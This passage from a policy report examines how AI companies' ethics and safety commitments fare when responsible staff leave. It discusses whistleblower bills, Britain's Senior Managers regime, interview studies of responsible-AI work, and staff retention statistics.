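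The bill has wide support but has barely moved. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes a letter of support from 22 organisations. In June 2026 the bill was still with the committee that received it 13 months earlier, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026)).

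The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, contains its own section against retaliation. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Binding federal safeguards on AI stalled again later that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). None of the whistleblower proposals appears to have become law since.

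### Britain's Senior Managers regime

Whistleblower law helps people who want to speak, but it does little about executives who make a promise and then leave without having to account for it. British finance had the same problem after the 2008 crisis, when regulators struggled to show which senior bankers were to blame for their banks' failures.

The Senior Managers regime began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. It works through several linked duties:

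- The regulator must approve a person before they take a senior post, and can refuse.
- Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, which the firm files with the regulator. Banks must also keep a map showing that no important area lacks an owner.
- When a post changes hands, a bank must take reasonable steps to give the new holder the information they need, including about unresolved problems.
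- A new employer must ask for references covering the past six years. The old employer must disclose relevant misconduct, and must correct the reference if it discovers something later.
- If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove the failure.

Managers remain responsible for their past conduct after they leave. In April 2023 the banking regulator fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration five years earlier that had locked many customers out of their accounts. He had failed to make sure a supplier was ready.

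Regulators have also used the regime to protect whistleblowing at least once. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter. No equivalent regulator could fine the chief executive of an AI company personally for doing the same.

### Could it work for AI companies?

British regulators have considered a limited version for banks that use AI. In October 2022 they asked the industry whether each firm should make one senior manager responsible for AI. A year later they reported that most respondents thought this unhelpful, arguing that firms use AI in many departments and that the managers of those departments already answer for the results. In January 2026 a House of Commons committee asked for guidance on how well senior managers need to understand the AI systems they are responsible for.

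These proposals concern companies that use AI rather than those that build it, and no government appears to have proposed the full regime for frontier developers. But the duties would closely fit several of the cases. OpenAI left its head of preparedness post vacant for 11 months, whereas a British bank can normally cover a senior post for only 12 weeks before the person filling in needs approval. A map of responsibilities would show who took over Bakalar's subjects. A handover duty would have required Inflection to record its White House commitments before almost everyone who knew the details went to Microsoft.

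Anthropic already has part of this arrangement in its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the company chose the officer, wrote the list of duties, and can change both. A bank that removed an inconvenient responsibility from a senior manager would have to tell the regulator.

The largest obstacle is that the regime depends on licensing. British regulators can approve bankers because banks need permission to operate, but an American AI company needs no permission to train a model. It would be much easier for California to require developers to name the people responsible for each part of their frameworks than to create a licence. That would give outsiders someone to question, but nobody could ban that person from the industry.

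Financial firms have complained about paperwork and slow approvals, and in July 2025 the British government proposed reducing both the paperwork and the delays. Regulators have also fined few senior managers, so supporters have to argue that the regime works mainly by making people more careful, which is hard to measure. Personal fines would need to be far larger at companies where a researcher may hold $20 million in shares. British banks can also take back bonuses years after paying them, and AI companies could treat vested shares in the same way. But the power to take back shares made OpenAI's exit agreements so threatening, so an independent body would have to decide when companies could use it.

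Giving one person formal responsibility without enough power is also risky. An ethics lead who can only advise would be easy to blame when a product causes harm. Britain reduces this problem by applying the strictest duties to people who run part of the business. An AI law would need to do the same, and the person named as responsible for a release should be the executive who can stop it.

References between employers could also hurt the people whistleblower laws try to protect. If OpenAI had been under the British rules when it dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni, it might have had to describe the breach of trust it alleged to every regulated employer that asked over the next six years. Under British guidance, firms should be fair and give people a chance to comment on an allegation before it goes into a reference. The three could then have recorded their denial, but a cautious employer might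 still have chosen another candidate.

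## What interview studies and workforce figures show

Most of the people in the seven cases were senior or outspoken enough for journalists to follow their careers. Few ethics, safety and policy staff are that prominent, so the cases may be unusual. Interviews with less prominent staff, and counts of how many people join and leave each company, give some idea of how widely the same patterns hold.

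### What 161 studies found

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies or work on its ethics there. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers that concerned AI rather than software in general and drew on evidence from people in industry. The earliest study they found dates from 2019, and they stopped collecting in August 2025.

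Interviews are the most common method in this research. The reviewers counted 106 papers that used them, with 27 participants on average, compared with 28 that used surveys and 26 that used workshops. Three used workplace observation, and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how a launch decision happened and what the ethics staff thought of it, but they can't easily show whether losing an ethics lead changes a company's products, because researchers can't see what the same company would have done if the lead had stayed.

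More than 120 of the papers reported that companies often put building and launching products ahead of responsible AI. Teams lacked staff, time and money, and managers resisted work that would add costs or delay a launch. Companies employed few people in policy-focused roles, and those jobs were often "fragile". Some staff worked well beyond their formal duties to keep projects going, which contributed to burnout. Start-ups generally had more trouble than large companies.

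That is a count of papers, so it doesn't mean three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Several papers may describe the same few American companies, and frustrated employees may be more willing to talk. The reviewers were also judging their own field. All nine had written papers that met the review's criteria, and five worked at Microsoft Research. Even so, the complaint appears in studies by many researchers from 2019 to 2025, so it is unlikely to come from a few bad employers.

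The review also found progress. Studies since 2023 describe more formal jobs, regular tests for fairness and committees that review risky products. At some companies, keeping good records of a model's performance now counts towards an employee's targets. One researcher, Vaast, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously.

Most of the studies cover older systems that classify or predict, such as software that screens loan applications. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. The interviews are therefore more relevant to the ethics teams at Google, Twitter and Meta than to OpenAI's preparedness team.

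### Why a policy can have little effect

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) explain this neglect through decoupling, the gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice or results. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal rules to look legitimate to outsiders, while daily work can go on much as before. For example, a head teacher may introduce a new teaching policy but rarely visit classrooms to check whether teachers follow it.

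Later scholars separated two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, staff don't do what the policy requires. OpenAI's unmet computing pledge is probably an example. In means-ends decoupling, staff follow the policy, but it does little to achieve its goal. Meta's chatbot rules may be an example, because several departments reviewed them and still approved passages that the company later called erroneous. Outsiders find means-ends decoupling harder to detect, because the company can truthfully say that it carried out every review.

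Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many others refused because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and some gave no reason. Four of the interviewees would not let the researchers record them.

These refusals could bias the results in either direction. People with a grievance may have been more willing to take part, which would make companies look worse than they are. But people with the most serious stories may have refused because they had the strictest agreements or the most to lose. The study can show that certain problems exist, but not how common they are.

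### Launches, targets and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues found three main barriers to ethics work, and product launches were the most immediate. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model. Coworkers were usually friendly. One interviewee recalled them saying, "We don't have time for this", without any hostility to the idea of ethics work.

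*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports similar findings from interviews with 26 people at eight technology companies in 2023. A scientist on one ethics team summed up the instructions for a major launch: the team had three months to do the work, and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

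Targets were another barrier, because companies judge teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, while the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by letting harmful activity spread than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, but often no law or standard set one.

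Frequent reorganisations made both problems worse. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't get the knowledge that would have helped him do the job better and avoid repeating earlier projects. Ali and colleagues infer that reorganisations could also break up the working relationships that ethics staff depend on, but the detailed evidence comes from one intern.

Other studies make the inference more convincing. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), and found that they often relied on personal contacts to get information and have their concerns heard. Ahlawat and colleagues heard about models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left. If so much knowledge depends on individuals and their personal contacts, moving people to new teams can destroy it even when nobody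 leaves the company. Meta's break-up of its responsible AI team in 2023 carried this risk, although most members stayed at the company.

In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees whom companies make responsible for ethics. Ali and colleagues report that Metcalf, Moss and boyd found this work conflicts with three beliefs common in technology companies. Roughly, these are that technology can solve most problems, that talented people can be trusted to decide well, and that the market should determine what gets built. Replacing an ethics owner may not resolve the conflict, because the successor would face the same beliefs.

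### One person's risk

The interviewees had no formal authority, so they had to persuade colleagues one at a time. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" for this reason. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Another looked for the most influential person on each team before presenting any results.

This puts the risk of objecting on individuals. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to find a serious problem around the time of a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with no protection that he could see. In Hirschman's terms, he used exit (leaving) to avoid being forced into voice (objecting). Some of the unexplained departures from AI companies could have a similar cause, which would not show up in pay figures or public disputes.

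Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Gebru's departure from Google. People in these groups may also feel more obliged to speak up, because they have experienced discrimination.

Many responsible AI workers don't have a team. Of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked on their projects alone and 11 did the work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. If one of those volunteers leaves, the company has no vacancy to fill. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company laid off a senior ethics employee and someone else informally continued part of the work for free.

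The interviewees in 2019 had been with their employers for an average of five years and five months, so they were not people who changed jobs often. The average may overstate how long such staff usually stay, because interviews with current staff are more likely to reach people who stay a long time. It also measures time at the company rather than time in an ethics job, and about half of those with official roles had moved into them from other work there. Some had left by October 2020, but Rakova and colleagues don't say how many.

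By 2023 the jobs looked less secure. Turnover was so high that Ahlawat and colleagues included people who had left the work within the previous three years. Several participants lost their jobs shortly before or after taking part. One participant said that an ethics team's work "really can be wiped out overnight".

### What can survive a departure

Ethics work lasted better when teams built it into processes or tools that others had to use. Some companies added an ethics review to the release process, alongside existing privacy and security checks. Elsewhere, engineers added fairness measures to the software for A/B tests, which try two versions of a product on different users. The measurements then appeared even when nobody from the ethics team was involved.

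Even when a measurement is kept, someone still has to act on it. The ethics staff in the study generally had more control over finding problems than over fixing them. Model cards are similarly limited, because they can document a problem without ensuring that anyone fixes it.

Building ethics into routine procedures also narrows its scope. The title of Ahlawat and colleagues' paper plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can launch. They found that product teams accepted ethics work that reduced legal risk, improved quality or dealt with a public crisis. One manager saw "virtually no way" to get a fairness problem fixed if it carried no legal risk and the fix would hurt the product. This suggests that when the person who made a promise leaves, the parts most likely to survive are those that a lawyer or product manager already wants.

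Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop, where participants proposed a stronger remedy. They wanted people at several levels of a company, from employees to board members, to be able to stop an AI system without being overruled. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the study's four authors, later worked at Twitter, where her team had no such veto.

### An objection to the idea of a gap

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that decoupling is too simple an explanation because it assumes that a company has a clear principle and then fails to follow it. In their view, people work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data, tools and users.

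The evidence comes from 14 interviews with people who design or oversee AI for fighting human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, commercial developers and members of support groups. They broadly shared a commitment to stopping exploitation but disagreed about what it required. For example, some features of online escort advertisements can point to trafficking but also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Using them may help investigators find victims but may also put other people under surveillance.

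The study is small and covers an unusual field, but it is relevant to continuity when staff change. A new ethics lead could keep a predecessor's promise in good faith and still apply it differently, because much of its meaning depended on the predecessor's judgement. Written reasons and records of past decisions would help the successor more than the text of the promise alone. The argument explains less about cases like Superalignment, where executives turned down specific requests for computing power.

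### How long people stay

The best-known retention figures come from a venture capital firm, SignalFire (2025), which used public LinkedIn profiles to work out how many new employees were still at a company two years after joining:

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire counted only people who had joined at least two years earlier. Nolan's report in Fortune described them more loosely as "employees hired over the last two years", which would include someone who had started the previous week. Under that definition, a company could improve its rate just by hiring quickly.

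The rates cover employees in general rather than safety or ethics staff, and Meta's rate covers the whole company because Meta AI has no separate LinkedIn listing. People fill in their own profiles and sometimes leave out dates or get them wrong. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) added that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to judge because both companies were still so small and young.

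Departure rates also differ by occupation. SignalFire (2026) did not update the two-year rates, but it found that about 9% of engineers left 12 large technology companies, compared with about 13% of sales and design staff. If those are annual rates and stay constant, 83% of engineers and 76% of sales and design staff would remain after two years. Rates for ethics and policy staff could differ from those for engineers by as much or more. SignalFire reports the share of AI companies' employees who work in recruitment, finance and law, but has no category for ethics or policy.

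A retention rate also measures the wrong thing for this purpose, because it counts people who leave a job but stay with the company. A promise has a responsible person only if somebody stays in the job. All three of OpenAI's heads of preparedness moved to other work inside the company, so each would have counted as retained when they gave up the post.

### Three people and one promise

Suppose three employees know how a commitment works and have agreed to look after it, and each decides independently whether to stay. If each has a 67% chance of staying for two years, which is SignalFire's rate for OpenAI, the chance that all three stay is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 30%. At Anthropic, which has the best rate at 80%, it is about 51%. Some turnover in such a group is therefore normal and not in itself a sign of trouble.

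The promise is much more likely to last if only one of the three people has to stay. The chance that at least one stays is 96% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one.

But colleagues often leave together. A team may follow its manager to a rival, or the company may close it. In the most extreme case, all three stay or all three go:

| Outcome after two years | 67% rate | 80% rate |
|---|---|---|
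| All three remain, deciding independently | 30% | 51% |
| Nobody remains, deciding independently | 4% | 1% |
| Nobody remains, if they stay or go as a group | 33% | 20% |

When three people understand a commitment instead of one, it is well protected against separate resignations but hardly protected if their whole team is closed. Twitter's ethics group and Inflection's staff were both lost this way. A company that wants a commitment to last should therefore spread the people who understand it across departments.

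The calculation applies SignalFire's rates to people SignalFire didn't measure separately. The rates also describe the first two years after someone joins, and an employee who has been there for five years may be more or less likely to leave.

### How size and growth distort the figures

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. A difference in company size alone can produce ratios like these, so they don't necessarily show that engineers strongly prefer Anthropic.

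Suppose one company has 4,000 engineers, another has 500, and every engineer has a 2% chance of moving to the other company in a given year. On average, the large company loses 80 engineers to the small one and gains ten, a ratio of 8 to 1. Engineers at both companies are equally likely to move, so the ratio arises only because the large company has eight times as many of them.

The small company would need room for 80 new hires, which a fast-growing start-up might have. Growth can also create the same imbalance between companies of equal size. If one company hires 800 engineers in a year, the other hires 100, and each takes 5% of its hires from the other, 40 engineers move one way and five move the other.

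SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted for company size. "More likely" suggests a rate per person, but the firm partly attributes the DeepMind ratio to DeepMind's larger staff, which makes sense only if it compared raw numbers. OpenAI was probably much less than eight times as large as Anthropic in the years SignalFire studied, so some of the imbalance likely reflects Anthropic's appeal or its faster hiring.

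Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 technical staff at ten AI companies using public information from August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports the results:

| Company | Hires for each departure | Yearly growth in technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported |
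| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

In early 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, even though noncompete clauses delay some moves. Current and former staff gave reasons for the departures including rivals' pay, low morale and a shift from open-ended research to commercial products. Zeki's researchers thought tighter rules on publishing had also made DeepMind less attractive.

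Growth also affects these ratios, even when companies lose the same share of their staff. Suppose two companies each start the year with 1,000 technical staff and lose 100 of them. One doubles in size, so it has to hire 1,100 people, or 11 for each departure. The other grows by 10% and hires 200, or two for each departure.

Growth rates allow a rough correction for this. Anthropic makes 22 hires for each departure, a net gain of 21, so growth of 152% implies that about 7% of its technical staff leave each year. The same calculation gives about 21% for OpenAI. These are only estimates because they combine growth rates averaged over several years with hiring ratios for 2025, but they are consistent with SignalFire's finding that Anthropic keeps more of its staff than OpenAI does.

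Another SignalFire report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, found a very different hiring rate, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all adding engineers only two to three times as fast as they lost them. The two figures may cover different jobs and periods, but such a large gap is a good reason not to rely on either alone.

Zeki's data contains little information about ethics and policy leads because it excludes managers, executives and non-technical staff, which rules out people like Clark, Ball and Suleyman. It probably covers safety research jobs like Benton's, but the published results don't separate safety researchers from the people who make models more capable. Bakalar was formally a member of OpenAI's technical staff, so a count like this might have included her without identifying her as an ethicist.

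### How to measure the movement of ethics and policy staff

A direct measure of staff moves would classify people by the work they do, because job titles vary so much. Hall and Sun already counted policy teams this way, and following the same LinkedIn profiles over time would show where those staff go next. Ethics and safety jobs would need a similar count.

For each person, the records should include:

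- their duties, and whether they could block a release
- the dates they held the post, as well as the dates they worked for the company
- whether they resigned, lost the job or moved to another team
- where they went next
- who took over, and after how long

The data would have to cover people who stayed, since a list of departures can't give a rate. It should also include engineers of similar seniority at the same company. If a third of each group leaves in the same period, the cause probably isn't specific to ethics.

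Companies have most of this information in their personnel files, but outsiders would have to piece it together. LinkedIn is unreliable for recent moves, as Bakalar's profile still listed her OpenAI job after news of her departure. Published author lists are a useful supplement. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, lists 29 authors, and Zeki found that 13 had left the company. Researchers could do the same check for the model cards paper, which has nine authors, or Facebook's fairness research, which has 16.

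Small samples would still make retention rates imprecise. If 16 of 20 ethics employees stayed for two years, the observed rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Researchers would need roughly 180 people in each group to reliably distinguish a rate of 67% from one of 80%. To get that many, they would have to combine data from many companies or many years, which would hide differences between individual employers.

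Even good figures on staff movement would not show what happens to a company's promises after the people responsible for them leave. To study this, researchers could take a large set of published commitments and record when the responsible person left and when the company changed the text, the budget or the team. They could then compare these with commitments whose responsible person stayed. This comparison is essential because companies can also drop commitments when the people responsible stay. Anthropic, for example, dropped its implied promise to pause while its founders were still in charge. Repeated interviews with the same people, like Vaast's, could help explain the results, as long as their contracts allow them to answer.
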